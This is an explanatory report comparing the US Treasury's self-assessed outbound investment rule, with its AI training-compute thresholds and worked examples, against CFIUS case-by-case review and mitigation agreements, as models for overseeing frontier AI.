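# Self-assessed investment bans and case-by-case committee review: two ways to control AI investment

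## What the two systems are and how the United States came to have both

Investment control laws restrict who may invest in which companies, usually for national security reasons. The United States has two such systems. In the first, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American businesses one at a time. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or send it to the President, who can block it. The second system is a set of Treasury regulations, known here as the outbound rule, that covers American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including some that develop artificial intelligence. The rule has been in force since 2 January 2025. Investors decide for themselves whether it bans a deal, requires them to report it or does neither, and they are liable if they are wrong.

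People who design oversight for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, face much the same choice. They can write down which models are dangerous and let developers classify their own, or they can have officials examine each one. American investment law interests them because it uses both approaches. Its case-by-case review has decades of cases behind it, and its self-assessed ban is already built partly around a legal definition of dangerous AI.

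### Why governments care who invests

Investors usually provide more than money. A venture capital firm that buys a tenth of a young company may also find it a chief engineer, introduce it to customers and coach its founders through the next round of fundraising. Other investors may see the firm's involvement as a sign of quality. In the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), or Executive Order 14105, President Biden called these advantages "intangible benefits" and gave them as a reason to restrict American investment in China. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the outbound rule, adds that the Chinese government seeks to direct companies to obtain sensitive technologies and to compel them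 to share the results with its military and security services.

That theory explains why the rule exempts investments in publicly traded securities. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange doesn't coach the company. But companies can also use investors' money to hire engineers and buy chips, and the Congressional Research Service asks in *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) whether exemptions for passive investment still let Americans help build Chinese technology with military uses.

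All of this concerns outbound investment, which *FDI Oversight* (Land, Busbee and Long, 2023) describes as money flowing from an American company to acquire a company or asset abroad. Inbound investment is money flowing from a person abroad into the United States. It can be dangerous because an owner can appoint managers, read the source code and look through customer records. In 2019 CFIUS raised concerns that a Chinese company's stake in the dating app Grindr gave foreigners access to Americans' personal data, and the company sold its stake. A property's location alone can also be a concern. In 2012 President Obama blocked a Chinese-owned firm from buying a wind farm business because the business was near a Defense Department site.

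### Rules, standards and three questions that people run together

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, so people can look up what it requires. A standard is a general phrase that gets its content case by case, as someone applies it to particular facts. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

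Investment law uses both fixed thresholds and tests that require judgment. The outbound rule exempts certain passive stakes in investment funds if they are worth $2 million or less, which is easy to check. Two careful officials could disagree, even with the same file, about whether a foreign purchase of an American business meets the test for blocking it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security, and must also find that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the risk.

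Each system has elements of the other. CFIUS administers some plain rules, such as a requirement to file when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses. The outbound rule includes a standard that calls for case-by-case judgment. The rule applies mostly to investors who know, or have reason to know, what kind of company they are dealing with, so much depends on whether they made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Investors who commented on the draft asked for a list of steps that would protect them if they followed it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury declined and added a paragraph committing itself to judge each inquiry on the totality of the facts, so a company's lawyers cannot tell for certain from the rule how much checking is enough.

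For any such system, it helps to ask separately who makes the decision, when they make it and on what criteria. Fixed criteria don't have to go with self-assessment, or open-ended criteria with a committee, although debates tend to assume they do. A licensing office can work through a fixed checklist, so that officials make the decision but have little discretion. Under negligence law, people judge their own conduct in advance by a vague standard, and a court decides years later whether they judged well.

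Under the outbound rule, the investor decides before the deal whether it is allowed, mostly by applying written criteria. Treasury can investigate afterwards and force a sale if the deal was banned. Under CFIUS, officials decide based on a broad assessment of risk, usually before the deal closes, but if the parties never filed, the committee can open a case at any later date. Treating who decides, when, and on what basis as separate questions keeps an objection to one from being mistaken for an objection to another. For example, someone who thinks the outbound rule's definition of dangerous AI is out of date objects to the criteria, and having officials apply the same definition would not fix that.

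### CFIUS, from 1975 to 2018

In the mid-1970s, oil-exporting countries were buying American stocks and bonds at a rate that alarmed Congress, and some people suspected political motives. President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The committee was to analyse trends, offer guidance on consultations with foreign governments and review investments that might have major implications for the national interest. It had no means of enforcement for more than a decade, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

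In 1988, as Japanese firms were buying American defence suppliers, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which put the review process into statute and gave the President power to stop a deal. The President first used that power in 1990, against the purchase of MAMCO, an aerospace company, by China's CATIC. In 2006 a Dubai company tried to take over commercial operations at six American ports. In the uproar, members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment, and the company sold the port business to an American owner. A 2007 law then established the committee itself in statute.

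The largest expansion came with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. Until then the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. As Land and colleagues explain, critics saw a loophole, because a foreign buyer could learn to copy a sensitive technology without taking control. The 2018 law extended review to smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some purchases of land near military sites. It also required filing in some cases.

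A particular deal or group of buyers prompted most of these reforms. Committee review suits that kind of politics because officials with a general mandate can take up a new concern, such as ports and later personal data, without waiting for someone to define it.

### The outbound committee that Congress did not create

The 2018 debate also produced the first serious discussion of controlling outbound investment. *National Security Unbound*, a 2025 law review article by Chaisse, traces the idea of an outbound review to that year's hearings and drafting. After pressure from business, legislators diluted or dropped the outbound provisions and tightened export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology. An American fund could still invest in a Chinese chip designer as long as it transferred nothing on the control lists.

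Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn tried again in May 2021. The U.S. Senate's *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021) would have set up a new interagency committee under the U.S. Trade Representative. Companies would have had to notify the committee of covered transactions, the committee would have had 60 days to review each one, and the President could have suspended or prohibited a deal on credible evidence of an unacceptable risk. People called the proposal "reverse CFIUS" because it resembled CFIUS. At first, it covered much more than technology. Its list of critical capabilities opened with medical supplies, medicines and protective equipment, and the bill targeted companies that moved production of such goods to countries like China.

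On 4 February 2022 the House passed a large competition package that contained the bill's language, as *America COMPETES Act Would Stand Up a Committee* (2022) reported that day. The package became the CHIPS and Science Act that August, but Chaisse notes that negotiators had removed the outbound committee by then.

Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced a revised version in May 2023 that was even closer to a CFIUS review for outbound investment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* (2023) would have covered equity stakes and joint ventures, included artificial intelligence among its sectors, and required notice 90 days before an activity was due to start. The committee could have negotiated conditions with the parties or imposed them. That bill did not become law either.

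### Categories instead of cases

The executive branch acted first, when Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. The order required Treasury to write regulations that sorted deals into two classes: prohibited transactions, which involve technologies that pose an especially acute threat, and notifiable transactions, which investors may make but must report. It covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and applied only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

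The U.S. Department of the Treasury published its first public notice on the programme, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), alongside the order. Treasury did not contemplate case-by-case review, and the parties would have to work out for themselves which class their deal fell into. The law firm Dechert told clients in *The United States Establishes the Foundation for a New Outbound Investment Regime* that nobody would be able to save a prohibited deal by offering safeguards, as parties often can before CFIUS. In July 2024, Treasury issued the full proposal under the same title and ruled out licensing as well, so investors could not ask for permission in advance. They could only request a narrow exemption in the national interest.

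Officials who knew case-by-case review well deliberately chose self-assessment for the outbound programme. The Treasury office that runs the programme also runs CFIUS, and the law requires the head of that office to work mostly on CFIUS. The stated aims of self-assessment were clarity, predictability and a narrow scope that left most investment in China unaffected.

The final rule appeared in November 2024 and took effect in January, days before the administration changed. The new administration could easily have ended it, because the rule rested on a national emergency that the President has to renew each year, and the whole programme had been put under review. But in August 2025 the White House continued the emergency, and on 18 December President Trump signed a defence bill that included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act.

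By then, bills in Congress had proposed four models, which the Congressional Research Service lists as notification, outright prohibition in key sectors, sanctions against named companies and CFIUS-style review. The COINS Act draws on the first three. It keeps the two classes of prohibited and notifiable deals and adds a power to impose sanctions on certain Chinese-linked companies. Congress left out the review committee, which the House had voted for four years earlier.

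The Act widens the programme by adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. The law firm Steptoe expects the added countries to make little practical difference, since sanctions already keep most American investors out of them. Treasury must also start giving non-binding opinions to investors who are unsure about a deal, which gives officials a small role in individual cases again. The law's provisions last seven years, and Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations. In October 2026 it published a draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which would revise the AI ban, among other changes, and is open for comment until 7 December. The 2024 outbound rule applies until the new regulations take effect.

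### Why the comparison is confounded

Comparing the two systems is a poor test of self-assessment against committee review, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

The outbound rule covers only China, while CFIUS can review investors from almost anywhere. Its cases have included a Japanese steelmaker's purchase of U.S. Steel as well as Chinese bids for chip companies, and investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom may be exempt from some of its requirements. A flat ban is easier to defend when the government has already concluded that the country it covers is an adversary. Officials who review investors from both friendly and rival countries need room to treat them differently, whether or not committees are a good idea in general.

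The direction of the investment matters as much, because it affects how well the government can enforce conditions on a deal. When a foreigner buys an American company, the company remains subject to American law. CFIUS can require it to keep certain data from its new owner and can send someone to check. At the end of 2025, the committee was monitoring 234 sets of conditions of various kinds. When an American invests in a laboratory in Shanghai, officials in Washington can give orders to the investor but have little control over the laboratory. Conditions might therefore work badly for outbound deals even if an excellent committee reviewed them.

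This makes the raw numbers easy to misread. Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the outbound rule, while CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025 alone. The gap could mean that self-assessment spares everyone paperwork, but it could as easily reflect a smaller pool of deals, investors who stayed out of China for other reasons, or investors who should have reported and didn't. The outbound programme is also less than two years old, while CFIUS has existed for half a century.

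A cleaner test would compare the two designs in the same country and for the same direction of investment. The committee that Congress dropped in 2022 would have come close to providing that test. Without it, the better evidence comes from how each system works: what an investor must find out, what an official gets to see, and what happens when either is wrong.

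## How an investor decides whether an AI deal is banned, and the case for this design

Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to put $20 million into a start-up in Shanghai that trains language models. Before the fund invests, its lawyer has to answer five questions under the U.S. Department of the Treasury's outbound rule, without a ruling from an official. Is the investor a US person? Is the deal a covered transaction? Is the start-up a covered foreign person? Is its AI work on the rule's list? Does an exception apply? The answers determine whether the deal is prohibited, notifiable, or free, meaning that the fund can make it without telling anyone.

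### The investor, the deal and the company

Any company organised under American law is a US person, so the fund is one. American citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the country are also US persons. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a foreign company's employee counts as a US person during a business trip to the United States.

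An American on a foreign fund's investment committee may not knowingly direct a deal that the rule would ban for a US person, even if the fund itself is free to invest. To comply, that person must stay out of the decision, the deal documents and the negotiations. An American accountant who checks the target's finances on a manager's instructions isn't directing the deal, because the accountant has no power to approve it.

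If the California fund invests through a foreign company it controls, known as a controlled foreign entity, the fund is still responsible for that company even though it is not a US person. A US person controls a foreign entity if it holds more than half of the entity's votes or its board's voting power, is its general partner, or, for a pooled fund, is its investment adviser. The parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making prohibited deals, and must report its notifiable ones. To judge whether a parent did enough, Treasury considers factors such as compliance agreements, staff training, internal audits and whether the parent used its shareholder rights.

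The rule covers buying shares or the right to acquire them later, making loans that give the lender a share of profits or a board seat, entering joint ventures, and buying or building facilities in China for work on the rule's list. An investor who buys a convertible note has to assess it at purchase and again when it turns into shares. The rule can also cover investing in a foreign fund as a limited partner, who supplies capital but doesn't manage the fund. This investment is covered if the investor knows that the fund is likely to invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies and the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it.

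Advice alone is not a covered transaction. An American investor could coach the Shanghai start-up's founders and introduce them to customers without buying a share, and the rule would not apply unless this was a way of evading it. That is odd, since such help is the main danger the programme is supposed to address. But one commenter had argued that the emergency-powers law behind the rule doesn't let the government restrict the sharing of information. The U.S. Department of the Treasury replied that it was regulating only transactions, and that giving someone access to expertise or professional networks isn't a transaction.

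The start-up is a covered foreign person if it has the specified ties to China and does at least one of the activities on the rule's list. A company has those ties if its headquarters, main place of business or registration is in China, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board voting power, wherever it is based. In one of the U.S. Treasury Department's examples, a company outside China qualifies because six of its ten directors, who all have equal votes, are Chinese citizens who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. Even an American start-up can have those ties if its majority owner is a Chinese citizen without U.S. permanent residence.

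A company that does no AI work itself is still a covered foreign person if it has a stake in companies that do the listed work and they account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. In Treasury's example, a company gets 30 per cent of its net income from one such business and 21 per cent from another. The total is 51 per cent, so the company is covered. It would not be covered if the 30 per cent were a share of its capital spending instead, because the rule doesn't add different measures together.

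The rule applies to the start-up's activities on the day of the deal. If the start-up moves into military AI two years later, the fund doesn't have to sell its shares, or even monitor the start-up, provided the fund had no reason to expect the change when it invested.

### The AI tests

Among Chinese AI companies, the rule covers only those that develop a system meeting at least one of its tests for use or size. "Develop" applies to every stage before mass production, including substantive changes to someone else's model, such as removing its safeguards.

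A deal is prohibited if the company develops an AI system that meets any of these tests:

- The system is "designed to be exclusively used for" a military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purpose, or the company intends it for such a purpose.
- Its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations.
- Its training took more than 10²⁴ operations and used primarily biological sequence data, such as DNA.

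A deal is notifiable if the system meets none of those tests but does meet one of these:

- The system is "designed to be used for" a military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purpose.
- The company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots.
- Its training took more than 10²³ operations.

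Military purposes include weapons targeting, combat simulation, weapons design and logistics for combat systems. Mass surveillance counts whether or not the client is a government.

The two tests for military systems are similar. A deal can be notifiable if the developers designed the system for a potential military use. It is prohibited if they designed the system exclusively for such uses, or if the company intends a military use, even alongside civilian ones. Commenters warned that investors would struggle to tell "designed" from "exclusively designed". The U.S. Department of the Treasury kept both phrases and suggested that investors look at who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it has customised the model, what its tests measure and what training data it used. Treasury also noted that the compute thresholds would sometimes make it unnecessary for investors to draw this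 distinction.

Commenters asked Treasury to exempt medical robots and car systems. Treasury refused because the same software can control many kinds of robot and the government wanted to see those deals. An investment in a Chinese company that makes AI for surgical robots is therefore at least notifiable.

A deal that would otherwise be notifiable is also prohibited if the company does any of the work described above and is on any of certain government blacklists. The best known is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. The department restricts exports to the organisations on it.

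### Three models, worked through

The rule sets its compute lines without giving a formula. Engineers usually estimate training compute like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

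Take three imaginary start-ups. The first trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

That is below every compute threshold. If the start-up sells a consumer chatbot, the fund can invest without notifying anyone. But the margin is small, since the same model would reach the lowest threshold if it were trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

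The second start-up has a larger model that uses only part of itself at a time, as many now do. The estimate counts the parameters that are active for each token, here 37 billion, and the training data comes to 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This deal is notifiable. It would be prohibited if the training data were mainly biological sequences, because the lower threshold of 10²⁴ would then apply.

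The third start-up trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the upper threshold, so the fund is not allowed to invest, even if the model only helps children with homework.

| Model | Training operations | Consumer chatbot | Company intends it to control robots | Company intends it for military use | Consumer chatbot, company on the Entity List |
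|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited | Not covered |
| 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable | Notifiable | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A military purpose moves even the smallest model straight from the free class to the prohibited one, and a model over the upper line is prohibited whatever its purpose. The result in the top right cell follows from the blacklist provision, which applies only to companies that already do some listed work. Other laws may still restrict the deal.

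How a model was made can matter more than its size. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, if a developer combines several models or transfers knowledge from one to another, an investor must add up the compute used for all of them. Suppose the first start-up had trained its small model to imitate the third start-up's large one, a common technique called distillation. The total would be about 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the deal would be prohibited. To answer the compute question, the fund's lawyer therefore needs to know how the start-up made its model and which other models it used.

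A company doesn't come under the rule by adapting another firm's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is military, intelligence or surveillance work, or involves digital forensics, penetration testing or robots. A Chinese insurer that tunes a model to sort its own paperwork, for example, wouldn't become a covered foreign person by doing so.

Treasury chose the lowest threshold, 10²³, after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. Several commenters wanted the upper threshold set at 10²⁶, to match President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and one noted that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. Treasury kept it at 10²⁵ because it judged that Chinese models above that level were large and capable enough to matter for national security. It expected the thresholds to need changing as AI developed, and the rule requires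 it to reassess them periodically.

### Exceptions and exemptions

A deal that meets all these tests may still be exempt. The exceptions cover publicly traded securities and small stakes in funds. A limited partner with a larger stake is also exempt if they have a binding promise that the fund won't use the money for a deal the rule would restrict. Other exceptions cover money irrevocably committed to a fund before the rule took effect and shares that a company gives its employees as pay. An American who buys out all of a company's Chinese owners is also exempt if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.

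The exceptions for public securities and fund stakes don't apply if the investor gets more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. Those protections include a right to buy extra shares to avoid dilution and a power to block the sale of the whole company. A right to appoint a director would go beyond them. This limit fits the rule's rationale quite closely, because an investor with a say in management can pass on the sort of help that worries Treasury.

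If no exception applies and the deal is prohibited, the fund can ask the U.S. Treasury Department for a national interest exemption. Treasury consults other departments and weighs all the circumstances, including supply chains, defence production and American leadership in technology. It can attach binding conditions to an exemption. This process is the closest the rule comes to a CFIUS review, but Treasury expects to grant exemptions "only in exceptional circumstances", so a fund can hardly count on getting one.

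### What the investor has to know

This example has assumed that the lawyer has all the facts, but in practice they are often hard to get. Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024), a law firm's briefing for clients, warns that investors may find the compute thresholds difficult to apply because companies publish little about the compute behind their models. The start-up's military customers, if it has any, may be even harder to identify.

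For that reason, the rule makes liability depend on what the investor knew. Knowledge has three forms: actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that the fact is highly probable, and reason to know it. An investor has reason to know whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. To judge an inquiry, Treasury considers the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought, and its efforts to obtain and weigh public and private information. Treasury also considers whether the investor used commercial databases or deliberately avoided learning the facts, and whether there were warning signs such as evasive answers.

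Commenters asked for a less demanding standard. One proposed that the U.S. Department of the Treasury consider only information the investor already had. Treasury objected that this "could incentivize purposeful blindness". Others wanted protection for anyone who relied in good faith on the target company's answers. Treasury did not grant this, but it accepts that a written assurance from the company can help show that the investor had no reason to know, as long as no other information suggested otherwise.

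The standard can protect an investor who turns out to be wrong about a company. Suppose the fund asks sensible questions and checks the answers, but the start-up conceals a contract with the Chinese military. The deal is then not a covered transaction, even though the money has gone to the kind of company the rule targets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also explained in its 2024 proposal that it would not hold anyone liable for a poor inquiry if the company turned out not to be a covered foreign person. The fund breaks the rule only when the company does listed work and the fund either knew about that work or would have learned of it by asking properly.

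### Reporting, penalties and forced sales

If the deal is notifiable, the fund can close it and then has 30 calendar days to file a notification with Treasury. The form covers the deal's value and commercial rationale, the fund's resulting stake and voting rights, the company's ownership, managers and listed activities, and the known users of its technology. The fund's chief executive or another authorised person must certify that the information is accurate and complete, and the fund must keep its supporting documents for ten years.

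Treasury may follow up with questions, but otherwise the fund should expect only an automatic acknowledgement. Silence doesn't mean approval, because Treasury hasn't promised to decide anything.

A second 30-day deadline applies if the fund learns after closing that the start-up was already doing listed work when the deal closed. The fund must report the deal within 30 days of finding out, whether the deal would have been notifiable or prohibited. Only actual knowledge triggers this deadline, so the fund has no duty to keep investigating. But even after the fund reports the deal, Treasury can still conclude that the fund should have known earlier.

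The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 when the U.S. Treasury Department published its guidance in December 2024, and it rises with inflation. For the fund's $20 million investment, the maximum would be $40 million. The same maximum applies to failing to report a notifiable deal. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

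Treasury can also undo a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. That could hurt more than the fine, since an investor who has to sell a stake in a private Chinese company quickly may not find many buyers. Treasury considers whether an investor reported a violation voluntarily, but a report that the rule already required doesn't count as voluntary.

### The case for letting investors decide

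The basic structure came from Biden's order on investment in China, and the U.S. Treasury Department cites consistency with that order when explaining why it doesn't review cases. But Treasury also had to defend the details in two rounds of public comment, which drew 60 letters on its first notice and more than 40 on the full proposal. Its answers, and some of the letters as it summarised them, can be used to make a strong case for the design.

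Treasury wanted to restrict a small set of deals in "a targeted manner" and let most American investment in China continue as before. It expected detailed technical definitions to do this at less cost to everyone else. It considered covering whole sectors, such as all AI regardless of use, but concluded that the economic impact would be significantly greater. A review system would also affect harmless deals, because officials would have to examine a much larger number of them to find the dangerous ones, and their investors would have to wait. Under the outbound rule, an investor in a Chinese company that makes a small consumer chatbot doesn't have to notify the government or wait for its approval.

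Speed is the advantage that investors notice first. An investor who classifies its own deal can close as soon as it is satisfied with the answer. Even a notifiable deal doesn't have to pause, because the investor reports it after closing. Gibson Dunn told clients that the new regime would avoid "the often-lengthy CFIUS review process". Commenters had told Treasury that many venture capital deals move too fast for investors to read everything public about a target, much of which isn't in English. They were asking for lighter duties of inquiry, but their point also counts against case-by-case review, since investors in that much of a hurry are unlikely to wait for officials from several agencies to read the file.

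Self-assessment also avoids a queue. Fifty funds can close deals in the same week without waiting for one another, and a staff shortage at Treasury delays none of them. This would matter more if the programme grew, because a reviewing body has to hire more people as the number of deals rises or let them pile up, whereas investors in a self-assessed system use their own lawyers.

Written thresholds also help ensure that investors are treated equally. Treasury defined Chinese ownership by a 50 per cent test because it wanted "a bright line so that it is straightforward" for investors to apply, and one commenter praised the similar test for controlled foreign entities for the same reason. Another told Treasury that industry relies on a "stable, clear, and predictable regulatory environment". A model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train is over the threshold whether the investor is a famous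 fund with former officials on its staff or a fund unknown in Washington, and neither can use connections to change that result. Connections could still help an investor get a national interest exemption, which is one reason to keep exemptions rare.

The equality is only partial, though. The same criteria apply to every target company, but liability also depends on how well each investor inquired, which Treasury judges on all the circumstances. If two funds bought identical stakes in the same start-up on the same day, only one of them might be in breach.

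The rule leaves no room for bargaining because of how Treasury sees the danger. Treasury reserved the ban for work that it considered a "particularly acute national security threat". On that view, helping the company do the work at all is harmful, and it is hard to think of a promise by the investor that would remove the harm. An American fund could agree to give no advice, but its money and name would still help the start-up. If bargaining were allowed, investors would have every reason to offer such promises, and officials would have to spend time weighing them. A flat ban saves both sides that work and protects officials from pressure to find terms for a deal that ought not to happen. However, conditions might have made some prohibited deals safe, and the rule has almost no way of identifying them.

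Treasury also made the practical argument that investors already do much of the research. Before they buy, they routinely check a target's exposure to sanctions, corruption and lawsuits, and Treasury expected them to add its questions to those checks. Investors can also get answers more easily than officials can. A start-up that wants $20 million has a reason to open its records to the investor offering it, who can walk away if the company refuses. Officials in Washington have no such leverage over a private company in Shanghai. They could demand documents from the American side, but they would mostly get what the investor had managed to collect.

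The argument depends on the investor wanting to know the truth. A fund that is eager to close has a motive to stop asking once it has an answer that lets the deal go ahead, and a lawyer it pays may not press it very hard for more information. The knowledge standard and the penalties are meant to correct for this, so self-assessment depends on enforcement more than the arguments about speed and clarity suggest.

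Finally, the notifications give the government information about American investment that it didn't have before, without delaying the deals. Treasury wanted to see trends in the money going to Chinese chips and AI and to use them when it revised the rule. Some commenters thought the requirement did nothing about the threat and asked Treasury to drop it, and a report filed after closing can't stop the deal it describes. The requirement's value depends on whether Treasury uses the information to set better boundaries in the rule.

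Commenters were more enthusiastic about clear rules than about self-assessment itself. Investors and trade groups asked for definitions they could apply and for official help in applying them. Some wanted a list of covered companies so that software could check names automatically. Treasury refused because the list would change often and would probably miss companies, and investors might treat any unlisted company as safe. One commenter recommended a licensing system, in which officials would decide on investments in advance.

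## How CFIUS reviews a deal and negotiates conditions, and the case for this design

Companies that go through CFIUS can get a binding official answer about their own deal, which investors don't get under the outbound rule. In return, they have to give officials a lot of information, wait while several agencies study it, and sometimes change the deal.

### From filing to safe harbour

Suppose a foreign technology company wants to pay $50 million for 15 per cent of a Californian start-up that designs AI chips, along with a seat on its board. That stake might not give the buyer control, but CFIUS can also review some investments that don't. For CFIUS to review such an investment, the American business must be in one of the sensitive fields that the 2018 law covers, such as critical technology, according to *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024), a guide for company lawyers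 by the law firm Mayer Brown. The investor must also gain a board or observer seat, access to technical information that isn't public, or a say in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

Advanced chip designs often count as critical technology, so the board seat would allow the committee to review this deal. If the buyer gave up the seat and took none of the other rights, it could buy the same 15 per cent without a review, as long as the stake didn't give it control.

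Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing in some cases, such as when the start-up would need a licence to export its technology to the buyer. Other parties file because clearance protects a deal from later challenge.

The parties to a deal can file either a short declaration or a much more detailed notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It may then clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. That last answer gives them no protection if they go ahead. Steptoe warns that a declaration may be a poor choice for a deal that involves critical technology, complicated ownership or a foreign government, or that is likely to need conditions. The parties to such a deal may do better to start with a notice.

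Once CFIUS accepts a notice, it has 45 days to review the deal. Treasury runs the process with the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote.

If officials need more time, they can open an investigation of up to 45 days. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to this stage unless the committee has already determined that they will not harm national security. The committee can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, as it did eight times in 2025. CFIUS then clears the deal or refers it to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision.

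The longest path through these stages takes 45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120 days, or 150 if the parties began with a declaration. In practice, the process can take longer because the clock doesn't start until CFIUS accepts the notice, stops during a lapse in government funding, and restarts if the parties withdraw and refile their notice.

Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it normally has a safe harbour: neither the committee nor the President will review it again. The deal can lose this protection if the parties gave materially false information or materially breach the conditions. Investors have no equivalent protection under the outbound rule.

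The law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what the parties tell it, including the fact that they filed. Most of what outsiders know about individual cases therefore comes from the companies, and the committee's annual reports give mostly totals.

### Why the buyer matters

CFIUS's regulations divide risk into three parts. The threat depends on the foreign buyer's intent and ability to harm American national security. The vulnerability is how much the nature of the American business exposes the country to harm. The consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

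If the start-up is the only supplier of a chip that the air force uses in its radar, the vulnerability and the possible consequences are serious whoever buys the shares. But the threat depends on the buyer. It is small for a Canadian pension fund and large for a company that belongs to a rival government and supplies its army, and it might be somewhere in between for a fund from a friendly Gulf state that has close business partners in China. The committee could reasonably clear the first deal, recommend that the President block the second and negotiate over the third.

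A sensitive business can be safe to sell if the buyer poses little threat. A sale to a hostile company can also be safe if the business gives it little to exploit. For example, officials might see little risk in its buying a chain of bakeries, unless one of the bakeries was next to a naval base.

CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists considerations about both the American business and the buyer. Those about the business include government contracts, access to sensitive data and a field with few alternative suppliers. Those about the buyer include control by a foreign government, significant ties to third parties who might cause harm, a history of business in sanctioned countries, and a pattern of buying several companies in one sector or supply chain. Under a rule that classifies deals one at a time, an investor would have no reason to notice such a pattern, especially if different subsidiaries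 made the purchases.

The law also gives CFIUS a list of factors to consider, such as defence production and American technological leadership. The list ends with any other factors that the President or the committee finds appropriate, so a company can't tell from the list whether its deal will pass.

In February 2025, President Trump made it explicit policy to treat some buyers more leniently than others. In a memorandum, *America First Investment Policy* (White House, 2025), he told the agencies that review investment to ease limits on investors' access to sensitive businesses in proportion to the investors' "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. A buyer can therefore improve its chances by changing its business relationships.

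Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide chips, has been through CFIUS review with two foreign buyers. In February 2017 its then owner, Cree, gave up on selling the business to Infineon of Germany after CFIUS raised national security concerns that the companies could not resolve. In January 2026 the committee cleared Wolfspeed to issue shares to the American arm of Renesas, a Japanese chip company, as part of a bankruptcy restructuring, according to Wolfspeed's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Both buyers came from allied countries, so nationality alone probably doesn't explain the different results. Infineon wanted the whole business, whereas Renesas took shares in a company that needed to get out of bankruptcy, and nine years had passed. CFIUS doesn't publish its reasons, so outsiders can only guess which difference mattered.

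### How the parties bargain over conditions

When CFIUS finds a risk that other laws don't adequately address, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement or impose conditions itself. By law, it must first have a risk analysis that justifies the terms, and it must consider whether they are likely to be effective and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance.

For the chip start-up, an agreement might keep the radar designs on a separate computer network in the United States that the buyer's employees can't enter. It might also bar the buyer's director from receiving technical documents and require the start-up to appoint a government-approved security officer. An outside auditor could check the network every year. If the air force was worried about losing its supplier, the start-up could promise to keep making the chip for a fixed period and to consult the government before closing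 the product line. CFIUS used all these kinds of conditions in 2025, and also limited who could visit a business and set rules about where it stored its data.

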